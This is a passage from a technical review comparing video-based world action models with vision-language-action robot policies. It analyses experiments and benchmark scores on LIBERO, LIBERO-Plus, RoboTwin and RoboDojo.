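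Moving the fruit and blade together around the room did not change the physical result of the cut, but it raised the error with room coordinates from 0.86 to 1.00. The error with fruit coordinates stayed at 0.86. Moving the cut around a uniform round fruit raised the error with fruit coordinates to 0.93 but left the error with patch coordinates at 0.86. All these networks predicted poorly because they had trained on only 600 strokes, but the pattern supports the argument for camera coordinates, which is that a model learns more from limited data when an interaction looks the same wherever it happens.

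Simplifying the description too far removes information that the model needs. A cut 1.5 millimetres deep goes through peel 1.2 millimetres thick, but leaves 0.3 millimetres uncut when the peel is 1.8 millimetres thick. Without the thickness as an input, the network's best prediction for the remaining peel is 0.15 millimetres, which is wrong in both cases, and more training can't correct it. In Sun's simulation, hiding the thickness raised the error from 0.39 to 0.86.

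Patch coordinates also helped the robot choose among 18 possible strokes. On a scale where 0 is the best stroke and 1 the worst, its choices averaged 0.23 with patch coordinates, 0.65 with room coordinates and 0.68 with fruit coordinates. But this advantage depended on locating the patch precisely, since an error of about 1 millimetre in each direction made the predictions no better than guessing the average. Every test involved peeling, so the experiments covered new positions and shapes but not new kinds of task.

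### Is AoE a fair judge of its own pupil?

AoE both trains and scores the generator, so the generator might learn to produce patterns that only AoE can decode. One group of LIBERO tasks gives a small hint of this, as AoE succeeded more often there with Cosmos's VITA videos (79.2%) than with recorded ones (74.0%). However, people also found the VITA videos more natural, and the share of Cosmos videos that they rated plausible rose from 77% to 89.5%.

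Zhao and colleagues checked this by replacing AoE with two other inverse dynamics models after training. One, J-IDM, comes from *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). It learns how each pixel moves when each of the robot's joints moves, then finds the joint movements that best explain the change between two frames. The other comes from DreamGen, which *VeriTouch* (2026) describes as labelling generated videos with actions so that policies can be trained on them. The table shows success on LIBERO-Plus with videos from Wan2.2.

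| Inverse dynamics model | Recorded video | Predicted, without VITA | Predicted, with VITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AoE | 47.0% | 0.5% | 29.9% |
| J-IDM | 55.5% | 1.8% | 26.8% |
| DreamGen's model | 54.8% | 0.9% | 30.8% |

The gain is about as large with the other models, so VITA must improve the videos in a way that helps them too. But J-IDM and DreamGen's model had trained on data from the test environments, and LIBERO-Plus doesn't contain new tasks. Both models also succeeded in 58% to 67% of attempts with VITA videos of unseen RoboTwin tasks, but the researchers give no figures without VITA for comparison. They didn't repeat the experiment behind the main LIBERO result, 47.0%, with another model.

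On LIBERO-Plus, the generators without VITA failed almost completely on tasks they had trained on when only the lighting, the background or the wording of the instruction changed. So their near-zero scores on unseen tasks may not be due to the tasks being new. The failure on reworded instructions is particularly strange, since the scene is unchanged. In a separate test, Cosmos and Wan2.2 reached 54.2% and 50.0% without VITA after training on 50 demonstrations of each target task. The generators without VITA may have been unusually fragile, in which case VITA would improve a stronger generator less.

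The unseen tasks are also fairly similar to the seen ones. All the LIBERO tasks involve one arm moving objects around a simulated table or kitchen. In RoboTwin, one half of the tasks includes stacking two blocks, stacking two bowls and shaking a bottle, while the other includes stacking three blocks, stacking three bowls and shaking a bottle horizontally. Most of the unseen tasks therefore test new objects and arrangements, and few need a new kind of motion. This makes the generators' failure without VITA more striking, but it means we can't infer from the 47.0% figure how well VITA would do at ironing or untying.

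The test also measures only part of what a world model should predict. AoE recovers the gripper's movement, and the simulator then computes what happens to the object. The robot might therefore succeed even if the generated video shows the object moving wrongly, as long as the gripper's path is correct. VITA's gains show that a generator can learn where the gripper should go in a new task, but they are weaker evidence that it has learned how objects respond.

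### Why DreamZero did better

DreamZero averaged 39.5% progress on new tasks with a real robot, while Zhao and colleagues reported success rates below 1% in an easier simulated setting. These results seem hard to reconcile. Scoring explains part of the difference, because Zhao and colleagues give no partial credit. But Ye and colleagues counted 22.5% of attempts on the Franka arm as completed, which is still far above the 0.4% in simulation.

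Feedback probably explains some of the rest. DreamZero gets real camera images after each chunk of movement, but the robot in the LIBERO test followed a video generated from the opening image alone. If the predicted gripper was slightly too far to the left when it closed, the rest of the video showed it carrying an object that the real robot had missed.

DreamZero also doesn't need to recover its commands from a finished picture, so the commands can draw on information inside the network that the picture shows poorly. FastWAM's results give some support for this. Without VITA, FastWAM's own commands succeeded in 11.2% of attempts on the unseen LIBERO tasks, compared with at most 0.4% for AoE with predicted video. But FastWAM also gets new camera images as it works, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of producing commands directly.

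With VITA, the order reversed, and the separate generator and AoE reached 47.0% to 51.7%, compared with 23.6% for FastWAM. Once the video is accurate enough, an inverse dynamics model trained on thousands of hours of varied data may produce better commands than the part of a WAM that learned from one benchmark.

The training data also differed. DreamZero's varied recordings gave it many chances to learn how the gripper looks in different positions, while the generators in the LIBERO test trained on a much narrower set of tasks and scenes.

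*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* presents VERA, a system that keeps the video generator and the inverse dynamics model separate but uses new camera images after each chunk. On simple pushing and picking tasks with a real arm, DreamZero succeeded in 90% of attempts, VERA in 60% and the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ in 30%. A separate inverse dynamics model can therefore work with predicted video, at least on familiar kinds of task.

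VERA's designers blame its failures on the step from video to action, because the predicted videos in failed attempts showed the task completed. Ratings collected by Zhao and colleagues make this argument less convincing, since about two thirds of their failed videos also looked complete. But the inverse dynamics model can be the weak point. With the same video generator, VERA succeeded in 94% of attempts at one set of simulated arm tasks when it used J-IDM, and in none when it used a simpler inverse dynamics model. *TC-IDM* (2026) likewise found that the stability of the inverse dynamics model largely determined how well real robots could follow a video.

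Ye and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both trace most failures to the predicted video, but the faults differ. In DreamZero's examples, such as the bread and the oven, the video showed the wrong plan. In the LIBERO test, the video often showed the right plan, but the gripper in it was too inaccurate for the robot to follow. VITA directly addresses only the second fault. Running AoE on DreamZero's predicted videos, with and without new camera images after each chunk, would show how much of DreamZero's success depends on feedback and how much on producing the commands directly.

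## Fast-WAM and OpenWAM-Study: which part of prediction helps a policy

DreamZero beat VLAs trained on the same robot recordings, but its trials couldn't show which part of its design was responsible. At least four features could explain the result. DreamZero's network had already learned from web video, and it kept learning to predict video during robot training. It also generated a video of the future while the robot acted. The fourth feature is that it predicted full video, though a single image or a compact description of the scene might have worked as well or better.

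Several groups have since varied these parts separately. Prediction may help through training, by improving the internal features a network uses to describe the present, or through generating a future during the task, which would give the robot something closer to foresight.

### Fast-WAM: prediction in training only

The first of these tests appeared in March 2026. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, built a WAM that learns to predict video during training but generates none while the robot acts. A WAM that generates video first chooses its actions according to

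$$p(a \mid o, c) = \int p(v \mid o, c)\, p(a \mid o, c, v)\, dv,$$

where $o$ is the current image, $c$ the instruction, $v$ a possible future video and $a$ the next chunk of actions. The integral averages over all possible futures, so the result depends only on the current image and the instruction. In principle, a network could learn the left-hand side directly and never generate a video. Generating one helps only if the two factors on the right are easier to learn or carry over better to new situations.

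Fast-WAM joins the video generator Wan2.2, with 5 billion parameters, to an action network with 1 billion. The two networks share information through attention, which lets one part of the input draw on chosen other parts. The action network can draw on the video network's features of the current image, but not on future frames. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}},$$

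where $\lambda$ sets the weight of video prediction. The second term can therefore affect the actions only by changing the features that both tasks use. When the robot acts, the video network processes the current image once, and the whole calculation takes 190 milliseconds. A version that generates the video first takes 810.

Yuan and colleagues trained three other versions with the same networks and data. The table shows their success rates.

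| Version | Predicts video in training | Generates video while acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Together with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Actions only | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing video prediction from training lowered success by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO, while generating video during the task changed it by about a point or less. The version trained without video prediction, a pretrained Wan model that learns to output only actions, is one of the controls missing from the DreamZero experiments. It also did worst on a real robot, folding a towel in 10% of attempts after 60 hours of demonstrations. So even a model pretrained on web video benefits from predicting video during robot training. Yuan and colleagues conclude that prediction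 may help mainly by improving the network's features.

The effect of generating video varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Generating video lowered success at pressing a stapler from 94% to between 51% and 54%, but raised success at moving a stapler onto a pad from 71% to between 83% and 87%. Some of this may be variation between training runs, but the generated video could also help the robot with some tasks and mislead it in others.

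The training data included every task in these tests, as well as RoboTwin's randomised scenes. A policy trained on hundreds of examples of a task in similar surroundings has little need to predict what will happen next, so these tests were unlikely to show much benefit from doing so.

### OpenWAM-Study: what the action network needs

Wang, Huang and colleagues published a longer series of comparisons, OpenWAM-Study, in *OpenWAM* (September 2026). They also used RoboTwin, and for most comparisons trained on the same mixture of tidy and randomised scenes that Yuan and colleagues used.

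They first built WAMs on four video generators with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. Success rose with size, but the largest generator beat the 5-billion-parameter one by only 1.4 points. The generators also differ in design and training data, so size may not be what raised success. DreamZero gained far more from its larger generator, perhaps because its robots worked in unfamiliar places.

Next, they varied which network could draw on the other's features.

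| Connection between the networks | Success on RoboTwin |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| The video network draws on the actions | 87.6% |
| The action network draws on the video | 92.4% |
| Both directions | 92.2% |

Actions clearly benefited from the video network, but video prediction gained nothing useful from the actions. This seems to conflict with Fast-WAM, which reached 91.8% on the same benchmark although its actions couldn't use future frames. That may be because Fast-WAM's actions could still use the video network's features of the current image, whereas Wang and colleagues describe their first setting as having no communication between the networks. If so, the five-point difference would measure the value of the video network's features in general, rather than the value of the predicted future. But a robot could hardly succeed in 87% of attempts without seeing the table, so some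 visual information must have reached the action network even in that setting.

Keeping separate networks for video and actions also helped. Two networks linked by attention succeeded in 92.4% of attempts, compared with 85.5% for a single network that handled both, the type of design DreamZero uses. A version that generated the video first and then inferred the actions succeeded in 88.0%.

Another comparison tested more directly whether the policy plans in video and then follows that plan. A WAM generates video and actions by removing noise over several steps, and it can finish one before the other. If the policy follows a video plan, denoising the video ahead of the actions should help. Wang and colleagues tried several schedules with the video ahead and several with the actions ahead, and none beat denoising both at the same pace. They take this as support for the view that prediction mainly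 improves the network's features.

Finally, they tested pretraining on 600 hours of other data before training only on RoboTwin's tidy scenes. One version used only robot recordings, and two combined 350 hours of first-person human video with 250 hours of robot recordings. Pretraining helped a little in tidy scenes and much more in randomised ones. The robot-only version did best in tidy scenes, and the versions with human video did best in randomised ones. It hardly mattered whether the human video came first or was mixed in.

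This fits the idea that a network learns about varied scenes from human video and learns control from robot data. After pretraining, it also became better to let each network use information from the other.

### A video, an image or a description

A network that predicts a full video must model every frame up to the end of a movement. *ImageWAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the video generator with an image-editing model, which had already learned to change a picture according to an instruction. Given an image of the table and the instruction "wipe the table", the model learns to produce the frame at the end of the next chunk of movement. While the robot acts, the model takes one denoising step and passes its internal features to the action network, without finishing the picture.

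ImageWAM succeeded in 93.4% of attempts on RoboTwin and 98.4% on LIBERO, slightly more than Fast-WAM. The gap is much larger on LIBERO-Plus, where Wang and colleagues list success rates of 83.1% for ImageWAM and 51.5% for Fast-WAM. Under camera changes, the rates are 80.8% and 16.4%. ImageWAM also needs about a sixth of the computation of WAMs that generate video.

An image-editing model learns from pictures before and after a change, not from the motion in between. ImageWAM's results suggest that pretraining on video isn't essential for these benchmarks. However, ImageWAM changed both the pretraining and the prediction target, so its lead could come from either. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting one frame stops errors from building up over a video. That can't directly explain ImageWAM's lead over Fast-WAM, which generates no frames while acting.

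*Robust-WAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept video prediction and also trained the action network to predict DINOv3's summaries of eight future frames. DINOv3 is an image network whose summary of a picture changes little with lighting and texture. This raised Fast-WAM's success on LIBERO-Plus from 49.7% to 58.9%. Predicting the summary of the current frame instead raised it only to 52.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came from predicting the future and the rest from learning a description less sensitive to lighting and texture. The benefit of prediction is clearer here than in the DILL experiments, where a version without prediction coped with swapped cameras just as well.

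Yan and colleagues trained policies on a real arm under white light and tested them under purple and cyan light. The added target raised the success rate of GE-Act, another WAM, from 57% to 80% over 150 attempts with each version. It made little difference under white light. *DiffWAM* (2026) proposes another target, the difference between successive frames, meant to focus training on what changes.

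In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran another control missing from the DreamZero experiments. They trained a vision-language model, which had learned to interpret images and video but not to generate them, to predict a future frame as well as actions. On one of the four groups of LIBERO-Plus tasks, success rose from 87.7% to 90.3%, but training took almost three times as much compute. They then replaced frame prediction with a simple extra loss that gives the slow, smooth part of a movement more weight than its jitter. Success rose to 93.1%, with almost no extra compute. So prediction can help without a pretrained video generator, but a gain on this benchmark doesn't show that the network has learned physics, because a loss that concerns only the arm's movements helped even more.

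### Faster-WAM: a smaller action network

In *Faster-WAM*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a way to raise Fast-WAM's low score on LIBERO-Plus without making the policy generate the future. They suspected that a large action network overfits to the limited robot data and loses some of what the video network learned from the web. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a policy needs to generate the future when conditions change.

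They therefore cut the action network to a single layer. This layer receives a weighted mixture of features from all 30 layers of the video network, with only 720 weights to learn. The instruction and the robot's joint readings now reach the action network only through the video network.

| | Fast-WAM | Faster-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| RoboTwin | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 51.5% | 78.3% |
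| Time per chunk of actions | 196 ms | 52 ms |

Faster-WAM and Fast-WAM start from the same Wan model, predict video in training and generate none while acting, so Faster-WAM's 27-point gain on LIBERO-Plus must come from how it uses the video network's features. Removing the direct inputs to the action network accounted for a substantial part of the gain. Removing them may work like remedies for shortcut learning, because an action network that receives joint readings directly can fit the demonstrations while making less use of the scene. On a real arm in familiar conditions, Faster-WAM succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts and Fast-WAM in 64, so the benefit seems limited to unfamiliar conditions. Ma and colleagues don't claim that one layer is the best depth.

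### When generating the future helps

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that whether generated video helps a policy depends on how familiar the conditions are. It compared policies that could use generated video with otherwise matching policies that couldn't. On practised tasks with a simulated humanoid, access to the video lowered success by 2 points in one comparison and 4 in the other. On LIBERO-Plus, where conditions are less familiar, it raised success by 16 and 15 points.

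They also changed the predicted future inside a working policy to see whether its actions changed, a test the DreamZero trials lacked. Mixing up to 50% noise into the predicted future altered the actions by less than 1% and barely affected success. Swapping the order of the two predicted steps lowered success by 6 to 11 points on the practised tasks and by 24 to 32 points on LIBERO-Plus.

The predicted future therefore influences the actions, and the order of events seems to matter more than the details. But training never included futures in the wrong order, so part of the drop may be due to the input being unfamiliar.

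Tang and colleagues also compared training objectives. On LIBERO-Plus, imitation alone succeeded in 78.0% of attempts, and adding video prediction raised this to 81.2%. Adding forward dynamics helped only marginally. This is disappointing if prediction is supposed to teach cause and effect, because forward dynamics most directly trains a network to predict what an action will do. Tang and colleagues suggest that with limited data a network can learn this objective through shortcuts. When they added forward and inverse dynamics only in the last fifth of training, success reached 83.2%. On the practised humanoid tasks, imitation alone did best.

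None of the robot trials described so far in this comparison tested a new task category. Fast-WAM's trials and most of OpenWAM-Study used practised tasks in familiar kinds of scene. The pretraining tests in OpenWAM-Study and the tests of ImageWAM, Robust-WAM, Faster-WAM and VLANeXt changed only conditions such as the camera, lighting, layout or wording. Zhao and colleagues tested Fast-WAM on unseen LIBERO tasks in their VITA experiments, but these mostly involved familiar motions.

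Tang and colleagues came a little closer by splitting the Droid recordings by the meaning of the task, so that the test tasks differed from the training tasks. Adding video prediction to imitation cut the average squared error in the predicted actions by 9%. But no robot carried out these actions, and the experiments on causal confusion showed that a policy can match held-out recordings better and still perform worse.

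The strongest evidence for foresight comes from *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, November 2026), which trained policies on Droid and tested them on six tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, such as putting a can in a mug or folding a towel. Fast-WAM and the video-first policy used the same Wan generator and action networks of the same size.

| Policy | Generates a future while acting | Successes in simulation | Successes on a real arm |
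|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 11 of 120 | 8 of 60 |
| Video first | Yes | 116 of 120 | 48 of 60 |
| iWAM | Takes a single step towards one | 110 of 120 | 51 of 60 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | No | 39 of 60 | Not tested |

These gaps are far too large to be chance, but Fast-WAM can't have failed only because it doesn't generate a future. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ doesn't generate one either, and it succeeded in 65% of simulated attempts, though it had learned from much more robot data. Fast-WAM often handled the wrong object or stopped after a missed grasp, so it may have learned poorly from data as varied as Droid. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions, wording and goals of LIBERO tasks, the video-first policy led by only 3 to 7 points, depending on how the researchers trained the two policies. Most of the Droid tests were pick-and-place tasks. They involved new surroundings and object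 combinations, but probably no new task category.

iWAM's results help explain what kind of foresight a policy needs. Suppose a sponge is equally likely to move left (−1) or right (+1). From pure noise, the first step of an ordinary flow-matching model points towards the average, 0, which tells the action network nothing about which way to move. Kapoor and colleagues trained the video network to jump from noise to the finished future in one step, so that negative noise might lead to −1 and positive noise to +1. The features from that single step then describe one particular future, even though the program never produces the video.

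Training also has to match each predicted future to the recorded actions. If the operator moved the sponge right, iWAM runs the jump backwards to find noise that leads to a future in which the sponge moves right, and trains the action network on the resulting features. With random noise, the features might describe a leftward movement when the recorded actions moved the sponge right, so the action network would learn to ignore the features.

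This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that noise in the predicted future does little harm, and DreamZero-Flash's ability to act on a video that is still mostly noise. In unfamiliar surroundings, settling on one possible future before moving may help a policy more than predicting the future accurately.

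## Benchmark comparisons of video-based and language-based robot policies

Researchers disagree about whether published WAMs or VLAs cope better with unfamiliar conditions. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that WAMs were robust to many changes, while VLAs usually needed more varied robot data to match them. Six months later, Wang and colleagues concluded that WAMs do better in familiar conditions and VLAs in unfamiliar ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models each group compared and the data those models were trained on.

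Zhang and colleagues tested policies on two simulated benchmarks that vary the camera, lighting and other conditions. One was LIBERO-Plus, and the other was their own RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which is based on RoboTwin's two-armed tasks. The WAM Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 82.2% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, and LingBot-VA in 74.2% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. WAMs did especially well with image noise, new lighting and rearranged objects. Hybrids that add some video prediction to a VLA generally scored between WAMs and VLAs.

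They see simpler training as a big advantage of WAMs. The VLA $\pi_0$ learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data before it was trained on particular tasks, and $\pi_{0.5}$ learned from several kinds of robot as well as images and text from the web. Cosmos-Policy skipped this stage. Its designers trained a video generator with 2 billion parameters directly on demonstrations of the target tasks. But LingBot-VA had 16,000 hours of robot data, so its result on the two-armed tasks doesn't show that video pretraining can replace robot data.

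Zhang and colleagues also found that WAMs took at least 4.8 times as long as $\pi_{0.5}$ per planning step. This is no longer true of all WAMs. On one consumer graphics card, Ma and colleagues measured 68 milliseconds per chunk of actions for $\pi_{0.5}$, 4,757 for LingBot-VA and 52 for Faster-WAM.

### LIBERO-Plus scores

Wang and colleagues built a WAM, OpenWAM-α, and pretrained it on about 6,400 hours of human video and robot data. They compared it with published models on eight simulated benchmarks. They considered a comparison of StarVLA, a VLA, with Fast-WAM to be the cleanest evidence for their general conclusion about WAMs and VLAs, because neither model had been trained on general robot data.

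The video-based policy Fast-WAM did better than the language-based StarVLA in familiar conditions. On the RoboTwin benchmark, Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.9% of attempts and StarVLA in 88.3%. When both were trained only on tidy scenes, Fast-WAM succeeded in 77.8% of attempts in tidy scenes and StarVLA in 46.5%, but both almost always failed in randomised scenes. StarVLA did better on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, where it succeeded in 74.1% of attempts and Fast-WAM in 51.5%.

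Wang and colleagues suggest that WAMs fit their training data better because video gives them more to learn from than actions alone. This agrees with the Fast-WAM experiments, where removing video prediction from training lowered success. Wang and colleagues attribute WAMs' weakness in unfamiliar conditions to errors that build up over long predictions. VLAs don't make such predictions. The table shows LIBERO-Plus scores from their comparison and Faster-WAM's overall score from Ma and colleagues.

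| Model | Type | General robot training | Camera changes | Image noise | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | Yes | 87.2% | 97.7% | 89.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | VLA | Yes | 78.4% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| ABot-M0.5 | WAM | Yes | 70.5% | 75.5% | 83.4% |
| ImageWAM | WAM | No | 80.8% | 93.8% | 83.1% |
| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | No | 75.8% | 92.7% | 82.2% |
| Being-H0.7 | WAM | Yes | 82.0% | 93.5% | 82.1% |
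| Faster-WAM | WAM | No | – | – | 78.3% |
| StarVLA | VLA | No | 52.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | Yes | 56.4% | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | Yes | 33.8% | 39.8% | 69.2% |
| $\pi_0$ | VLA | Yes | 13.8% | 79.0% | 53.6% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | No | 16.4% | 37.7% | 51.5% |

Accumulating errors don't explain these scores well. Fast-WAM generates no frames while acting, so it has none in which errors could build up, and Faster-WAM scores 27 points higher although it learns from the same kind of video prediction. ABot-M0.5 also learns to predict several frames of video, and it does almost as well as $\pi_{0.5}$.

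The comparison with StarVLA also depends on the choice of Fast-WAM. ImageWAM, Cosmos-Policy and Faster-WAM had no general robot training either, and all three beat StarVLA. This supports the claim by Zhang and colleagues that WAMs can be robust after simpler training, although a video generator's pretraining may include footage of robots. Among models with general robot training, the two best are VLAs. In the full comparison by Wang and colleagues, seven VLAs average 77% and six WAMs average 75%. Scores within each family span more than 30 points, so whether a model is a WAM or a VLA is a poor predictor of its score.

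A general problem with long predictions also would not explain why OpenWAM-α succeeded in 97% of attempts under new lighting but only 34% under camera changes. Wang and colleagues give two further explanations that fit these results better. OpenWAM-α had much less one-armed robot data than ABot-M0.5 and Being-H0.7, and its data came from fewer sources. It also predicts video in a compressed form designed to reproduce pixels, and this form changes a lot when the camera moves or the image becomes noisy. Being-H0.7 uses V-JEPA 2.1 features, which represent what is in a scene more than its exact appearance.

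Some policies that predict pixels, such as ImageWAM, are not fragile. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, an October 2026 study, compared the effects of adding different prediction targets to VLAs. Features from image networks such as DINOv3 helped most in unfamiliar conditions, but targets designed to reproduce the image still improved on training with actions alone. The best design depended on the length of the task, the change in appearance and the number of demonstrations.

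Other benchmarks in the paper by Wang and colleagues give mixed results. On VLABench, which tests how well policies follow language, OpenWAM-α had the highest success rate in familiar conditions. The best VLA outperformed the best WAM on new object categories (53.0% to 38.1%), but WAMs led on tasks that need common sense (58.0% to 48.4%) and on unfamiliar kinds of instruction (67.0% to 58.0%).

VLAs had a clearer lead on unseen combinations of steps in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA, succeeded in 32.1% of attempts and OpenWAM-α in 8.9%. Unseen combinations of steps are closer to new tasks than a changed camera position is. However, Xiaomi's model had learned from more than 100,000 hours of robot data, over fifteen times OpenWAM-α's entire pretraining set, so the gap may have little to do with video prediction.

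### Why LingBot-VA has two scores

Zhao and colleagues reported a LIBERO-Plus score of 35.1% for LingBot-VA in their VITA experiments. Ma and colleagues put it at 69.5%, 8.8 points below Faster-WAM. These two scores for the same model differ by 34 points, which is more than most gaps between WAMs and VLAs.

The most likely cause is the training data. The published LingBot-VA learned from 16,000 hours of robot recordings before its designers trained it on particular tasks. Ma and colleagues give RoboTwin scores for a version without this pretraining, which starts directly from the video generator Wan2.2. In tidy scenes, this version succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 92.9% for the pretrained one.

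If Zhao and colleagues also started from the video generator, that would help explain their lower LIBERO-Plus score. OpenWAM-Study found that robot pretraining helps much more in randomised scenes than in tidy ones, so a 12-point loss on RoboTwin could easily grow under new cameras and lighting. Camera inputs can also affect scores. OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus, but a version without a wrist camera scored 55.8%. A ranking that takes each model's score from a different paper can therefore reflect training and setup as much as how the models work.

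### Trials on real robots

On a real Franka arm, Wang and colleagues found that two WAMs, OpenWAM-α and LingBot-VA, did better than $\pi_{0.5}$, the only VLA tested. They trained each model on 100 demonstrations of each of six tasks, such as hanging a cup on a shelf or putting a block in a drawer and closing it. In 120 attempts (20 per task), OpenWAM-α succeeded 99 times (82.5%), LingBot-VA 93 times (77.5%) and $\pi_{0.5}$ 66 times (55.0%). The difference between the two WAMs could easily be due to chance, but both did much better than $\pi_{0.5}$.

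These were practised tasks on the same robot, so the result fits the view that WAMs learn their training data better. It doesn't conflict with the VLAs' higher scores on LIBERO-Plus, because that benchmark measures something else.

The second set of trials used the real-robot part of *RoboDojo*, a new benchmark (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This part has 18 tasks on three models of two-armed robot, with 100 training demonstrations of each task. A computer overlay helps staff put the objects back in the same places before each attempt, and three evaluators score the recordings under a double-blind protocol. OpenWAM-α succeeded in 24.4% of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 12.8%.

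With ten attempts per task, these rates represent 44 successes out of 180 for OpenWAM-α and 23 for $\pi_{0.5}$. Two tasks account for 12 of the 21 additional successes. OpenWAM-α stacked bowls and stored an object in a safe on every attempt, while $\pi_{0.5}$ stacked the bowls six times and stored the object twice. OpenWAM-α never succeeded at seven of the 18 tasks, so its overall lead doesn't mean it is reliably better at every task.

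Wang and colleagues also trained OpenWAM-α on demonstrations with a robot hand that was absent from its pretraining data, then tested it with that hand. In some attempts, they changed the objects, layout, lighting or background. On two of the tasks, stacking a toy tower and putting shuttlecocks in a tube, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts under familiar conditions and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 3. Under changed conditions, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 7 of 25 attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 4. OpenWAM-α's advantage may shrink when conditions change, but these samples are too small to tell.

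### VPP2 and whole-event prediction

In October 2026, the company Robotera and several universities released a WAM that did much better than most earlier ones on new combinations of familiar objects and goals. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why earlier WAMs often predict the wrong motion. Video generators are mainly designed for creative, attractive footage instead of accurate manipulation, and adding parts that produce actions can make them generalise less well. The researchers also think it is a problem that robot policies in general usually learn to match a simple instruction to a short piece of movement. Two seconds of movement labelled "put the sponge in the sink" might show the hand reaching, lifting or letting go. The same instruction then matches several correct movements, and the policy may rely on some other cue to choose between them.

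Their model, VPP2, starts from the same 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 as DreamZero. It first learns from clips of 1 to 12 seconds, each showing one complete step, with a detailed caption describing which hand moves, which object it handles and how. The researchers then train VPP2 to predict a fixed eight-second period in a single pass, which takes about 0.12 seconds. Finally, they add an action network and limit how much this stage can change the video network, so that the video network doesn't lose what it has learned.

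The video model generated videos from 50 pictures of robot workspaces with instructions. An AI evaluator judged that 90% of the videos followed the instruction, compared with 42% for a version trained on clips of fixed length. Matching the length of training clips to the instruction therefore seems to matter a lot, although this test assessed only the videos, not robot performance.

They also tested the policies on ALOHA, a real two-armed robot, across ten categories of task, without training them on the specific tasks. VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts, $\pi_{0.5}$ in 40.0% and a 14-billion-parameter Fast-WAM in 20.5%. The VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, scored between two WAMs built on similarly large video generators. In these trials, how a policy learns to predict seems to matter more than whether it predicts at all.

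It is still unclear whether all three models trained on the same data. Guo and colleagues say they did, but elsewhere say they trained VPP2's two competitors on the ALOHA recordings from its data. If so, VPP2 also learned from other robots and human video that the competitors lacked. VPP2 also works with a vision-language model that turns an open-ended request into detailed steps, so the trials isolate the effect of prediction only if the other policies had the same help.

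"Zero-shot" here means no fine-tuning on the tested tasks. The tasks may still have appeared in training, because VPP2's data include nearly all the public robot datasets that met the researchers' standards. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026), the ten task categories included picking up, placing, stacking, folding and pouring, which are all common in robot recordings.

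VPP2's results on LIBERO-OOD are easier to interpret. This benchmark recombines objects, layouts and goals from LIBERO into tasks that the policies haven't practised. VPP2 succeeded in 63.9% of attempts. Temporal Ratio, a method designed to help WAMs generalise as well as the video models inside them do, reached 59.4%. $\pi_{0.5}$ and Cosmos-Policy, which both did well on LIBERO-Plus, scored much lower, at 26.8% and 10.5%.

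Cosmos-Policy coped with most changes of camera, lighting and layout but failed almost completely when a new task combined familiar parts. A high LIBERO-Plus score is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy can do tasks it hasn't practised. On LIBERO-Pro, where Guo and colleagues moved objects or changed the requested task, VPP2 scored 45.0% and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 11.0%. The gap was widest for changed tasks, where VPP2 scored 47.8% and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 1.3%. The researchers took the other models' scores from earlier papers, so VPP2's broader training data may explain part of these gaps.

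### The RoboDojo rankings

RoboDojo's simulated part has 42 tasks in five groups. Policies train on 100 demonstrations of each of 34 tasks, plus extra recordings with varied scenery. The remaining eight, called Open tasks, require skills from the training data but have goals that no demonstration shows. For example, the robot might have to pick up an object that it grasped in training only as part of other tasks. The table gives success rates from the official leaderboard, as reported by Guo et al. and Wang et al.

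| Model | Type | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | WAM | 46.4% | 12.6% | 35.2% | 37.0% | 55.6% | 4.1% | 32.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General AI model | 32.7% | 28.3% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 38.7% | 31.0% | 22.5% |
| DM0.5 | VLA | 18.0% | 4.0% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | VLA | 28.0% | 6.0% | 18.8% | 23.7% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 13.9% |
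| OpenWAM-α | WAM | 25.6% | 4.1% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 11.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | VLA | 14.9% | 1.4% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

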